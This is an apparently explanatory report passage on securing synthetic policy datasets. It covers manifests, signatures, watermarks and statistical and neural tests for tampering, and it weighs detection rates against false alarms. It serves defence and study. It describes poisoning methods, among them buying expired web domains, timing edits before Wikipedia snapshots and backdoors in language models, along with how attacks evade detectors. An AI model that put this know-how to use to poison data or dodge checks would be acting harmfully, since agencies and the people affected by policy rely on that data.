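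Much of the guidance concerns data from the web. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses. When the owner of an address lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and replace the picture. According to the guidance, an attacker can often gain enough control of a collection to contaminate it this way for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. To guard against this, the curator can publish a hash of every item, and users can discard any download that does not match. Wikipedia releases copies of its text at known times, so someone who makes false edits just before a release could get them into as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia. These figures come from general image and text collections, but they matter to an agency that uses a language model as its generator.

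The guidance suggests adding clean or artificial examples to outnumber the poisoned ones when the poisoned ones are few. This advice looks weaker now because extra clean text did not protect the language models that Souly and colleagues tested later in 2025. In a simple table, adding real records would shrink a false effect, but adding artificial records generated from the poisoned file would only repeat it.

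For web data, the guidance proposes trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many of them. An item published across the Pravda network's many sites would pass a simple version of that test.

The guidance has no separate section on synthetic data. It mentions related practices, such as masking sensitive values with realistic false ones, but an agency has to work out for itself that it needs to sign both the data that goes into the generator and the data that comes out.

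### Standards for the record

A provenance standard gives the entries in a manifest common names, so that one agency's software can read another's manifest. The most general is *PROV-DM*, from W3C, which sets standards for the web. CDIF, a framework for sharing data between research fields, has adopted PROV's definition of provenance.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a nonprofit group of large companies, wrote a standard for datasets that companies buy, sell and share. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the standard's fields. Software developers have long used bills of materials, which list every component of a product. SPDX, one of the main formats for these lists, has had a profile for datasets since April 2024 (*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, 2025).

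| Standard | What it records | Adoption | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Files and other things, the activities that produced them, and who was responsible | A general model that other frameworks build on | No special field, but a generator run fits as an activity |
| Data & Trust Alliance | Source, history, legal rights, privacy, date, type of data, intended use, restrictions | 19 companies wrote version 1.0.0 | A general field for the method that produced the data |
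| SPDX Dataset profile | Origin, supplier, collection, preprocessing, size, intended use, biases, anonymization | Part of the SPDX standard since 2024 | No special field, but the entry for preprocessing can describe the generator |
| UK Data Service | Source, purpose, technique, software, code, seed, quality checks, structure | The Service recommends it to data producers | The whole standard is about synthetic data |

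The Alliance's standard has the most visible business support. Cybersecurity Dive names IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart among the 19 companies. OASIS, the standards organization that has taken over the work, says the Alliance's metadata are now also part of the model cards on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a first committee draft, dated May 7, to public comment until June 12. According to OASIS, the committee also plans tags for single columns. These tags could mark the artificial columns in a partially synthetic file.

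The evidence that the standard helps is thin. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports that the company reviewed datasets faster when it used the standard, but gives no figures and acknowledges that other improvements contributed. IBM had also helped write the standard. It tested whether the metadata were enough to judge a dataset's suitability for generating synthetic data, but that concerns the source data rather than the synthetic file. As an example of the risk to data buyers, Kristina Podnar, the Alliance's senior policy director, told CMSWire that a company could aim its campaign at the wrong customers if it did not notice that much of the advertising data it bought was synthetic.

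Experts disagree about how well bills of materials handle datasets. *TAIBOM* (2025) criticizes the SPDX format for treating data as static external files and having no way to track their provenance. This criticism seems to overlook the SPDX Dataset profile, which records origins and preprocessing. *TAIBOM* also calls CycloneDX, a rival format, too flat to show how datasets are related. It proposes signed entries that link each dataset to the training settings and the finished model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) similarly argues that a bill of materials should cryptographically bind datasets and transformations to the model. In policy analysis, that link would show which version of the synthetic file produced an estimate.

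Two more formats, SLSA and Croissant, each record part of the information needed. SLSA, a software standard, records who built a program, with what parameters and from which other components, so it suits a generator's code well. Croissant describes machine-learning datasets. According to *SetGo* (2026), it brings consistency to platforms such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML but does not diagnose missing information. Version 1.1, released in 2026, adds a section on governance and conditions of use (*A Policy Profile for Croissant*, 2026).

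For the job-training file, an agency could use the UK Data Service's standard to decide what to record, describe the links between steps in PROV's terms, and add hashes and signatures.

### Running the generator a second time

The provider's signature shows that nobody has changed the synthetic file since it was signed, but the provider could have edited the generator's output before signing it. To check, a second party can rerun the generator with the signed source data, code, settings and seed, then compare the hash of the output with the one in the manifest. If the hashes match, the provider did not edit any rows.

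The second party needs the confidential source data, but the agency made the synthetic file so that it wouldn't have to share that data. An audit office or another statistical agency may have legal access. An outsider could instead send code to a validation server, but would have to trust the owner's computers.

The UK Data Service wants the seed in the documentation so that others can reproduce the file, but for some generators this would weaken the privacy protection. The generator for the pilot tax file, for example, replaced amounts with random draws around a real figure. If the real figure is $41,300 and the draw adds $840, the file shows $42,140. Someone with the seed, code and settings might be able to recompute the $840 and subtract it. Differential privacy, a method that adds measured noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the result, has the same problem because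 its guarantee assumes that the noise stays secret. The agency can give the seed to the second party alone and publish only its hash, as in the sample manifest. The seed must then be long, because a computer could hash every five-digit number almost instantly and find the match.

Hardware can prevent an exact match even when everyone is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The graphics processors that train most neural networks split long sums among many units, and the order can differ from one run to the next. The resulting rounding differences can grow over thousands of training steps until the generator draws different rows. Generators based on decision trees usually run on ordinary processors and are easier to reproduce if the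 software versions match.

One solution is to sign the trained generator and rerun only the sampling of records, which is more likely to match exactly. The second party can check the training by retraining the generator several times and comparing the policy estimates, but this is a much weaker test. In the invented program, the provider could blame chance for a 2-point gap in a single file, whereas an exact rerun would expose even one changed row.

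Hashes can also match when the code itself has been tampered with. If a hidden line lowers employment among trained people from 60% to 58%, the second party's computer will run the same line and produce the same file. To catch this, someone has to read the code or, better, write a separate version from the documentation and check that it gives the same effect on average. That is easy for a generator with three numbers but may be impractical for a large neural network.

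An agency that generates text through a company's online service often cannot repeat the run, because the company may update or withdraw the model. The agency can still save and sign every prompt and answer, so that nobody can later discard the unfavorable ones without being noticed.

### Which kinds of tampering come to light

The table assumes that the attacker has not obtained anyone's private key.

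| Tampering | With a signed record | With a second run as well |
|---|---|---|
| A respondent lies | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Someone alters the source data before the owner signs | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Someone alters the source data after the owner signs | Detectable | Detectable |
| The provider uses false settings | Detectable only if they differ from the signed ones | Detectable if the second party also repeats the training |
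| The provider hides harmful lines in the code | Not detectable without reading the code | Not detectable without reading or rewriting the code |
| The provider edits the synthetic file before signing | Not detectable | Detectable if the run is exactly repeatable |
| Someone alters the synthetic file after the provider signs | Detectable | Detectable |
| Someone adds or swaps files before downstream training | Detectable if the recipient checks every input | No additional help |

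A signature on the source data can reveal only changes made after signing. In the sample manifest, the records office signed its export on March 2. If a clerk changed 100 outcomes in the export on March 3, the next check would fail, but it would not detect the same changes made in the database on March 1, because the signed export would already contain them.

An agency can shorten the time a clerk has to falsify new entries by hashing them every day and depositing the hashes with the audit office. The clerk could then falsify old outcomes only by submitting them as corrections under his own signature. An auditor who saw that one person had changed the records of 100 trainees from employed to jobless would have good reason to ask why.

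None of this works if the owner is the attacker, or if the false answer came from the applicant. A signature shows who vouched for the data, which may help to assign blame later, but it does not make the data true. C2PA is a standard for signed statements about where pictures and other media came from, and *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that software can verify such a statement without establishing that the content is true. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) gives a similar warning about SLSA records and bills of materials, which are strong evidence of how someone built a product but not that it is safe.

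The same problem is harder to solve for language models. An agency can hash an open model to confirm that it has the same file as everyone else, but the hash doesn't show what text the model was trained on. The NSA and its partners therefore suggest requiring the developer to certify that the training data contained no "known compromised data". An honest developer could sign such a certificate for a poisoned model, since 250 poisoned documents among billions of web pages may never be discovered.

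### Watermarks

Manifests are easy to lose when people copy text or tables. A watermark, by contrast, is a hidden pattern that the generator puts into the data themselves. In a common method for text, the model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before generating each word, then slightly favors one half. Someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the favored words.

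About 50% of the words in ordinary text would be ones the watermark favors. If the share in watermarked text is 70%, a 200-word passage has about 140 favored words instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance. A ten-word answer has about seven instead of five, and seven or more would occur by chance 17% of the time. A survey answer of "agree" is too short to carry a watermark. Rewording can also remove the pattern, and many models do not add one, so its absence does not prove that a person wrote the text. A watermark also does not show that the text is accurate, because a poisoned model would watermark its false statements too.

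Researchers have also proposed watermarks for tables. *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) describes one and names public policy among the fields that rely on tabular data. *TDGT* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for generating tabular data, reports a prototype and suggests that a watermark could show that a file came from a certified generator and that nobody has tampered with it.

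A watermark seems poorly suited to detecting small changes. One robust enough to survive ordinary editing will probably also survive changes to 100 rows in a file of 10,000, whereas changing a single row invalidates a signature. Watermarks could be more useful for recognizing synthetic records that have lost their manifest, so that an agency does not mistake them for real ones and train its next generator on them.

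## Testing a synthetic dataset for tampering

A signed record shows whether anyone changed a file after it was signed, but not whether someone had tampered with the data before then. To check for earlier tampering, an agency has to test the data. The table lists the main tests, starting with those that compare the data with facts the agency already trusts.

| Test | What it needs | What it can detect | Use on tables of records |
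|---|---|---|---|
| Counting records | The true number | Added or deleted records | Yes, on the source data |
| Comparing totals | The true total for each variable | A shift in one variable | Yes |
| Comparing pairs of variables | Trusted real records | A changed relationship | Yes, and the most useful for a policy estimate |
| Finding unusual records | The suspect file | Records unlike the rest | Yes, but a careful attacker can evade it |
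| Examining a neural network's internal activity | A network trained on the suspect data | Mainly backdoors | Sometimes; most of the evidence comes from images |
| Measuring each record's influence | The analyst's own model | Records that move the result a lot | Yes, mainly when the outcome is an amount |

Two numbers describe how well a test works: recall, the share of poisoned items it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of clean items it flags. Neither number means much without the other, since a test that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

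### Counts, totals and pairs

Mohus and colleagues, who designed associative poisoning, sort attacks into levels by the simplest check that would reveal them. They imagine a "dumb" detector that has certain statistics of the clean data and compares them with those of the suspect file. The next table gives the work each check takes for N records and M variables. Its last column applies each check to the invented example, in which someone altered 600 of 10,000 records so that a program with no effect appeared to raise employment by 14.3 percentage points.

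| Level | What the detector compares | Work | Steps for 10,000 records and 50 variables | Altered job-training file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of records | N | 10,000 | Passes: 10,000 before and after |
| 1 | Total for each variable | N × M | 500,000 | Passes: 3,000 trained and 6,000 employed, before and after |
| 2 | Joint table for each pair | N × M² | About 12 million, for 1,225 pairs | Fails: 1,800 employed trainees before, 2,100 after |

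The formulas given by Mohus and colleagues show that when a detector compares a fixed number of variables at a time, the work grows as a power of the total number of variables. Going from 50 variables to 100, for example, raises the number of pairs about fourfold, from 1,225 to 4,950. They nonetheless write that the time and memory needed "grow exponentially with the number of features", and conclude that nobody could run such a detector in practice. Growth is exponential only for a detector that compares all the variables at once, since a joint table of 50 yes-or-no variables has about 10¹⁵ cells.

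Extra rows in the source data could reveal invented respondents or the kind of added records that reversed the sign of an effect in Kim's simulation. Counting rows in the synthetic file does not help detect tampering, because whoever runs the generator chooses how many rows to draw.

Some attacks would also pass the pairwise test. The original invented program raises employment by 10 points. If half of each group are men, someone could alter 500 records so that the effect becomes 20 points for men and zero for women. The overall effect would still be 10 points, and every pair among sex, training and employment would have the same joint table as before. The ministry might then close the program to women. An analyst would have to compare variables three at a time to find this change. Fifty variables form 19,600 triples, which a computer can handle easily.

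### How many trusted records the pairwise test needs

An agency that suspects tampering in its own file does not have the true figures shown in the table. It could obtain trusted records by drawing a random sample of applicants and looking up their employment in another agency's payroll tax records. The sample size it needs depends on the size of the false effect.

Suppose that a share s of the people received training, that a share p of both groups truly have work, and that the synthetic file overstates the effect by Δ. The number of trusted records needed is about

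n = (z₁ + z₂)² · p(1 − p) / [s(1 − s)Δ²]

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). In the program without an effect, s is 0.3, p is 0.6 and Δ is 0.143, so the ministry needs about 440 trusted records. This treats the synthetic estimate as fixed. Allowing for random error in a synthetic file of 10,000 rows raises the requirement only to about 460.

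The ministry needs more records if it does not know which pair to suspect. Testing all 1,225 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 61 false alarms even in an untampered file. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair has a 0.004% chance of a false alarm. This raises z₁ to about 4.10 and the number of records needed to about 1,370. An attacker who wants to change the policy estimate must change the relationship behind it, so the ministry should decide in advance to test that pair by itself, then search the others.

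Small changes are much harder to detect this way. In the original program, detecting that someone had erased the whole 10-point effect would take about 770 trusted records. Detecting a reduction from 10 points to just under 8, which would be enough to end the program's funding, would take about 19,000 records, but the program had only 10,000 applicants.

The owner of the source data can do better by comparing each trusted record with the same person's entry in the database. If someone has altered 100 of 10,000 entries, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With 600 altered entries, about 50 checks give the same chance. One mismatch could be an honest mistake, but several that favor the same conclusion would be suspicious. A recipient cannot do this with a fully synthetic file, because no row belongs to a real person.

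A failed pairwise test does not prove tampering either. Generators distort some relationships without any tampering, as happened with pensions and wages in the pilot tax file. Even a small distortion becomes statistically significant with enough trusted records, so the agency also needs to know how large the generator's errors usually are.

The trusted records have to come from somewhere the attacker could not reach. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites experiments in which five defenses that rely on a verified set of examples failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. The pairwise test should be less fragile. If 1% of the trusted job records contained the same kind of falsification, they would show an effect of about 2.4 points instead of zero, far below the 14.3 points in the synthetic file. But if the agency copied its "trusted" sample from the altered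 database, the sample would contain the whole false effect and the synthetic file would pass the test.

### Searching for suspicious pairs without trusted records

Mohus and colleagues suggest a method for defenders who have only the suspect data. Defenders would measure how strongly each pair of variables is related, flag the pairs with the most extreme values, and make each flagged pair independent by resampling the data, changing labels or running the attack in reverse. The researchers acknowledge that this could remove much of the data and that some genuine relationships are stronger than those an attacker introduces.

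For a policy estimate, the method would do more harm than good. The false effect in the altered file corresponds to a correlation of only 0.13, and many unaltered pairs of variables, such as age and pension income, are probably far more strongly correlated. An attack that hides a real effect would look even less suspicious, because it would leave a correlation near zero. If the method did flag training and employment, it would make them independent, setting the program's estimated effect to zero. This happens to be correct for the program that had no effect, but it would erase the original program's 10-point effect.

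Mohus and colleagues add that a small trusted dataset or a short expert review could improve the method. For example, an expert who knew that similar programs usually raise employment by 2 or 3 points would have reason to question an estimate of 14.

### Looking for unusual records

Outlier detection flags records that differ from the rest. An isolation forest, one common method, repeatedly cuts the data at random points and treats a record as unusual if only a few cuts separate it from all the others. DBSCAN, also common, groups records that have many close neighbors and labels ungrouped records as noise.

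*CatBack* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack on tabular data, tested both methods on records from the Adult census survey, 2% of which were poisoned. The isolation forest found none of the 520 poisoned records and flagged 520 clean ones. DBSCAN found 94 of the poisoned records but flagged 14,204 of the 25,528 clean ones. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about three times as many poisoned records. On a much larger forest cover dataset, the isolation forest again found none of the poisoned records, and DBSCAN found 23% of them while flagging 14% of the clean ones.

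Both methods failed because the attack keeps the altered records close to the most common values in each column, so they can look more ordinary than many real people's records. Google's automated service for training models on tables gave no warning about the poisoned data either, and the backdoor worked in at least 97% of test cases on all five datasets.

Outlier tests work better against cruder attacks, such as a trigger value outside a column's normal range. But attackers can adapt to evade these tests, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) shows.

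Associative poisoning creates a more basic problem for tests that score rows one at a time. The altered job-training file has only two columns, so the rows for the 300 trainees falsely marked as employed are identical to those for the 1,800 who really had work, and any such test must give all 2,100 the same score. With more columns, a false entry may contradict others in its row, for example if a trainee marked as employed has no employer and no wages. An agency should check for such contradictions, but an attacker who knows the file can change the other columns too.

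Searching for exact copies takes little computation and can detect one particular attack. Some newer models predict an outcome for a new row from a table of example rows that the user supplies with it. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a check for examples with exactly the same features as the new row flagged every row under attack. Without an attack, the false alarm rate was close to zero on most datasets, but 9% on one about spam email and 29% on one about mammograms. The check would be useless on a file with only a few broad categories, because many real people would have identical rows.

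### Examining a model trained on the suspect data

Poisoned examples may look normal in the data but stand out in the activations of a neural network trained on them. Activations are the lists of numbers a network computes between its input and its output. If the network has learned to respond to a trigger, examples containing the trigger may produce a different pattern of activations from clean examples with the same label.

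Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, based a test on this idea. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the activations of every example with a given label. The next step is to subtract the average and find the direction v in which the activations vary most. Each example then gets the score

score = [(activations − average) · v]²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the network again. Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the poisoned and clean examples are far enough apart. Their proof requires the squared distance between the two groups' averages to be at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction and ε is the poisoned share. The distance must therefore be at least about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned and about 24σ when 1% are, so rarer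 poison has to differ more from the clean data for the proof to apply.

The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. As few as 250 poisoned images, 5% of one category, made the network misclassify about 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After the defender removed the images with the highest scores and retrained the network, the misclassification rate was usually within 1 percentage point of a clean network's. The method worked on the network's activations but not on the pixels.

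Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed a related test in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. It divides the activations for each label into two groups, so that examples within a group are as similar as possible. In their experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the test put more than 99% of the poisoned examples in a different group from the clean ones.

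Chen and colleagues' method always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. A group much smaller than the other is suspicious, because clean data tended to divide about evenly. The defender can also retrain the network without one group and then have it classify the omitted examples. If it classifies most of the "speed limit" signs in that group as stop signs, someone probably changed their labels. The method needs no trusted data, so an agency that has none can still use it.

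### How the two tests fared later

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) presented an image attack that spectral signatures mostly missed. In each test, 100 of a category's 800 images were poisoned and the defender could remove 135, but in most cases none of the removed images was poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activation clustering also has trouble with subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel. Attackers can also design poisoned images to produce the same activation statistics as clean ones, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

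Results can vary widely even against a simple attack. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested both methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, with a small white square as the trigger and five runs per setting. The spectral score below is the probability that a poisoned image ranks above a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Images | Poisoned | Attack success rate | Spectral score | Recall of clustering |
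|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 0.99 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.94 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 0.89 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 0.93 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 0.81 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0.55 | 0% |

Neither test detected the strongest attack on CIFAR-10. Tamang has a plausible explanation for the clustering test's failure, though he did not verify it. To limit false alarms, his version of that test flags a group only if it contains at most 35% of the images with a given label. Each CIFAR-10 category starts with 10% of the dataset's images, so if an attacker moves another 10% into one category, half of that category is then poisoned. Both halves would be too large to flag. Tamang has no explanation for the spectral test's failure.

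Clustering also raised false alarms. In five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data that differed only in random seed, it flagged about 3% of the images in two runs and none in the other three. This is a small study by one researcher, but it shows that an agency should test a detector on data like its own, at several poisoning rates, before trusting a result that finds no tampering.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that the usual settings for the spectral signature method were not the best ones in about two-thirds of the attacks tested on models of computer code. The best setting depended on the poisoning rate, which a defender normally does not know.

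The evidence on tabular data is mixed. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) found that spectral signatures clearly separated poisoned records from clean ones. That study used simpler triggers than those in *CatBack*, which keep records close to common values. The same test failed against the *CatBack* attack in more than 75% of cases, even though the defender knew the poisoning rate. Activation clustering also failed to separate the poisoned data in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), a study of sensor readings.

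Both tests are worth running if the downstream model is a neural network that judges individual cases, where a backdoor matters most. An agency that uses a regression or a decision tree would have to train a separate neural network just for the test. Neither test is suited to detecting an attack on a policy estimate. Mohus and colleagues argue, but did not test, that associative poisoning spreads a slight change over many records, so the activations it causes would look like those of any genuine relationship in the data.

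### Measuring each record's influence

Influence estimates measure how much the result would change if one record were removed. The direct method is to remove the record, refit the model and compare the results. Doing this for each of 10,000 records means refitting the model 10,000 times, which is easy for a simple regression but impractical for a large neural network. Influence functions avoid the refitting by approximating the change from a single fitted model.

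An early defense, Reject on Negative Impact, removes records that lower a classifier's accuracy. It could help against an attacker who wants to make the model less accurate overall. Chen and colleagues point out that this test does not work for backdoors, as do Tran and colleagues. A poisoned record may affect accuracy only on inputs that contain the trigger, and the defender has no such inputs to test.

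An analyst can also measure how much each record influences the policy estimate. In the altered job-training file, removing any trainee marked as employed lowers the estimated effect by 0.01 points, and removing any trainee marked as jobless raises it by 0.023. False entries have the same influence as genuine ones with the same employment status, so ranking records by influence does not help find them.

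With amounts, by contrast, one false income of $1 million among thousands of ordinary ones would appear at the top of the influence ranking. The same applies in an evaluation without a lottery, where a few unlikely participants can each count 20 times as much as others. Most of the 50 most influential records may be genuine, since rich people and unusual participants exist. But an attacker with only a few records must make them influential, so an auditor is most likely to find a small attack among those 50.

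### Filters for text

Text from a language model has no columns to compare, so defenders usually look for passages that seem out of place. Liang and colleagues, whose Virus Infection Attack hides the attacker's content in answers to unrelated questions, tested such a filter. It measures how unpredictable each word or word fragment is, averages the values over a few neighbors, and flags the text if the average rises too sharply.

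The filter caught 87.2% of insertions placed at random, 45.6% when the attack chose better places, and 29.2% when a language model also wrote connecting sentences to disguise them. The false positive rate was 13.6% throughout. A wider averaging window reduced it to 4.8%, but the filter then caught only 11.6% of the well-placed and disguised insertions.

Liang and colleagues report that 68% of the filter's alarms were real even for the disguised version. That figure fits a test set in which half of the texts were poisoned, while the poisoning rate in their attacks was 2%. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common the poison is. If a share π of the texts are poisoned, it equals

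π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

The table applies this to 10,000 texts, with a recall of 29.2% and a false positive rate of 13.6%.

| Poisoned texts | Poisoned texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,359 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 58 | 1,333 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 1,460 | 680 | 68% |

If 200 texts were poisoned, the agency would have to read about 1,390 flagged texts to find 58 of them, and would still miss the other 142. Deleting every flagged text unread would remove 14% of the collection and reduce the poisoned share only from 2% to 1.6%.

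Liang and colleagues ran the filter on the training samples, not on a poisoned model's output, so even the last row may not show how well the filter would work on synthetic data. That row may look more relevant because the attack often put its content into more than half of a poisoned model's output. But a model that has learned to produce the planted sentence may write it more smoothly than the attacker did, which would lower recall.

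Other text filters have done no better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried several on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones from a collection of mathematics exercises. Most versions found none of the poisoned examples, and even the best missed most of them. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) studied poisoned text written by a language model, which is closer to an agency's situation. It tested defenses that filter or paraphrase the text, in some cases with a defender who knew everything about the attack and its target, and concluded that poisoning can survive such defenses.

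Even a much better detector produces many false alarms when poisoned items are rare. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of images with captions. Across 19 poisoned collections, it had an average recall of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4%. Three older filters had average recalls between 7% and 47%. At those average rates, the new filter would flag 197 of the 200 poisoned items in a collection of 10,000, along with 529 clean ones, so 27% of its alarms would be real. The filter also relies on relationships between images and captions, which have no equivalent in a table of tax records.

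### When a filter removes genuine people

Deleting suspicious data can be almost harmless when the data are plentiful. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), removing the most unusual 10% of image-caption pairs from a poisoned collection cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1% and hardly changed the model's ordinary performance. Many of the removed pairs probably just had badly matched captions, which are common on the web.

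In policy data, unusual records often belong to people the policy is meant to help. Most of these tests look for a small group that differs from the rest, so they can also flag a genuine minority. The record of someone with a rare disability, an unusual mix of incomes or a dialect that was rare in the language model's training data can look as suspicious as a planted one. Tamang suggests a similar cause for the false alarms on clean photographs, where natural subgroups within a category may have formed their own clusters. *SAGE* notes that methods which assume no trusted data tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poisoned data.

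Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants in the original invented program had been out of work for more than five years, and that half of them received training. Suppose also that the program helps people in this group far more than anyone else.

| Invented data | Employed if trained | Employed if not trained | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed (1,000) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 30 points |
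| Everyone else (9,000) | 2,750 of 4,500 (61.1%) | 2,400 of 4,500 (53.3%) | 7.8 points |
| All applicants (10,000) | 3,000 of 5,000 (60%) | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 10 points |

If a filter removed the 10% of records that looked most unusual, and these were the long-term unemployed, the estimated effect would fall from 10 points to 7.8. The ministry renews funding only at 8 points or more, so it would close a program that works, even though nobody had tampered with the data. A generator trained on the filtered file would also produce no long-term unemployed applicants, so a later analyst could not tell from the synthetic data that the program had served them.

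When a test flags a record, an agency should check the record against another source and delete it only if it turns out to be false. The agency should also compare a filter's false positive rates for different groups before using it. For example, if a dataset has 10,000 clean records and a filter flags only the 1,000 that describe the long-term unemployed, the overall false positive rate is 10%, but the rate is 100% for the long-term unemployed and zero for everyone else.

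## Checking the policy estimate and correcting it

Tests on a dataset often can't show whether anyone tampered with it. An agency can still check whether other data produce a similar policy estimate, and how many false records would be needed to overturn the estimate. Either answer may be enough for a decision, even if nobody identifies any false records.

### Rerunning the analysis on the real data

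The most direct check is to run the same analysis on the confidential records through a validation server. The Urban Institute and the IRS built a first automated prototype in 2020 and 2021. MacDonald, Tyagi and colleagues (2024) report in *Validation Server* that researchers who tried it wanted more kinds of analysis, especially regressions, and a familiar programming language. The team finished a second version in early 2024.

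*Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype*, by Mendonca, Miller and colleagues, describes how a researcher uses the server. She writes her analysis in R, a language for statistics, debugs it on the synthetic file and submits the script. The server runs it, adds random noise to every result and shows her only the noisy results, with graphs of how much noise she would get at different levels of privacy. If the results are too noisy, she can use part of a "Review & Refine" budget to reduce the noise. When she is satisfied, she uses part of a separate "Public Release" budget to download the figures she may publish.

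The budgets exist because the noise averages out to zero. If the server answered the same question a thousand times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and recover the exact figure. Each answer therefore uses up part of a fixed budget. This also makes it harder for a sponsor to try 20 versions of an analysis and publish the best one. *Protecting Privacy and Expanding Access in a Modern Administrative Tax Data System* notes that such searching would quickly exhaust the budget.

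Some older services rely on human review instead of noise. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Validating Results* explains how researchers can check findings from its synthetic business database. An official reviews each analysis before release, and the Bureau warns of large delays. A verification server is more restrictive. *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021) defines it as a server that lets users check an estimate from public data against the confidential data without seeing the confidential estimate. The ministry in the invented job-training program could use one to find out whether the effect in its synthetic file was about right.

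### What the privacy noise costs

In the textbook form of differential privacy, the size of the noise depends on

b = Δ / ε

Here Δ is the most that one person's data can change the result, and ε is the share of the privacy budget allocated to that result. The noise is smaller than 2.3b 90% of the time. The tax prototype uses a related, more flexible method, in which the noise also grows with the result's sensitivity to unusual records. The next table applies the textbook formula to the original invented program, with a total budget of ε = 1.

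| Invented result | Most that one person can change it | Noise if it gets the whole budget | Noise if 20 results share the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect among all 10,000 applicants | 0.02 points | Under 0.05 points | Under 0.9 points |
| Effect among 40 rural applicants | 5 points | Under 12 points | Under 230 points |
| Average income of 5,000 trainees, with incomes up to $1 million | $200 | Under $460 | Under $9,200 |

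The first two rows apply if the server has to hide only each applicant's employment status. A rerun of the main estimate then has almost no noise, but a rerun for the rural group is too noisy to be of any use to the ministry. This check is therefore less likely to detect an attack aimed at a small group than one aimed at the whole program.

In *But Can You Use It?*, Snoke (2024) raises further problems with servers that rely on differential privacy. Methods for regressions lag behind those for simple counts, and their guarantees can fail when the data are skewed, as incomes are. Many methods also return a number with no measure of its uncertainty. An analyst who gets 10 points from the server and 8 from the synthetic file needs to know how much of the gap could be noise. The tax prototype helps somewhat by displaying an estimate of the 90th percentile of the noise.

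For tax policy, the prototype server's most serious limitation in 2024 was that it did not support weighted estimates, so it could not have rerun a revenue estimate. The project team has suggested that tax microsimulation models might eventually run inside a validation server. Even then, the noise would keep the parts of a total from adding up exactly to the total.

### Where the tax server stands in 2026

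The second version used public data in place of confidential data so that people could test it. It therefore did not let outsiders check an estimate on real tax returns.

*Sharing more, protecting more*, a Brookings commentary published after the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, describes the project as past the research-prototype stage. Members of the project wrote the commentary, so this is their assessment of their own work. The team is now adapting its synthetic data and validation server for state agencies. The commentary mentions "operational use" but does not specify which tools are in use.

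In October 2026, NSF's *IRS Statistics of Income Division*, a page on a government website for data applications, listed a proposal to pilot a validation server by studying how a tax credit for savers affects retirement contributions. The proposal appeared to be among 65 applications still under review. It would be a good test because it concerns an actual policy effect.

Staffing may matter as much as the software. Johnson reported in *Losing The SOI Joint Statistical Research Program Would Harm Tax Administration* that the IRS had suspended the program that lets outside researchers work with confidential returns, because too few employees were left to run it. The IRS has since opened applications for 2026. An automated server would reduce the work of reviewing results, but staff would still have to approve users and maintain the system.

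The check matters most to analysts who cannot see the returns. USAFacts' *Improving the Timeliness, Accessibility, and Usefulness of Tax Data* (2026) explains that the Congressional Budget Office relies on the public-use file and can access confidential return data for only one limited provision. Until a server is open, analysts may be able to check a revenue estimate based on a synthetic file only by asking the Treasury or Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, which have detailed return data, to repeat the calculation.

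### The synthetic American Community Survey

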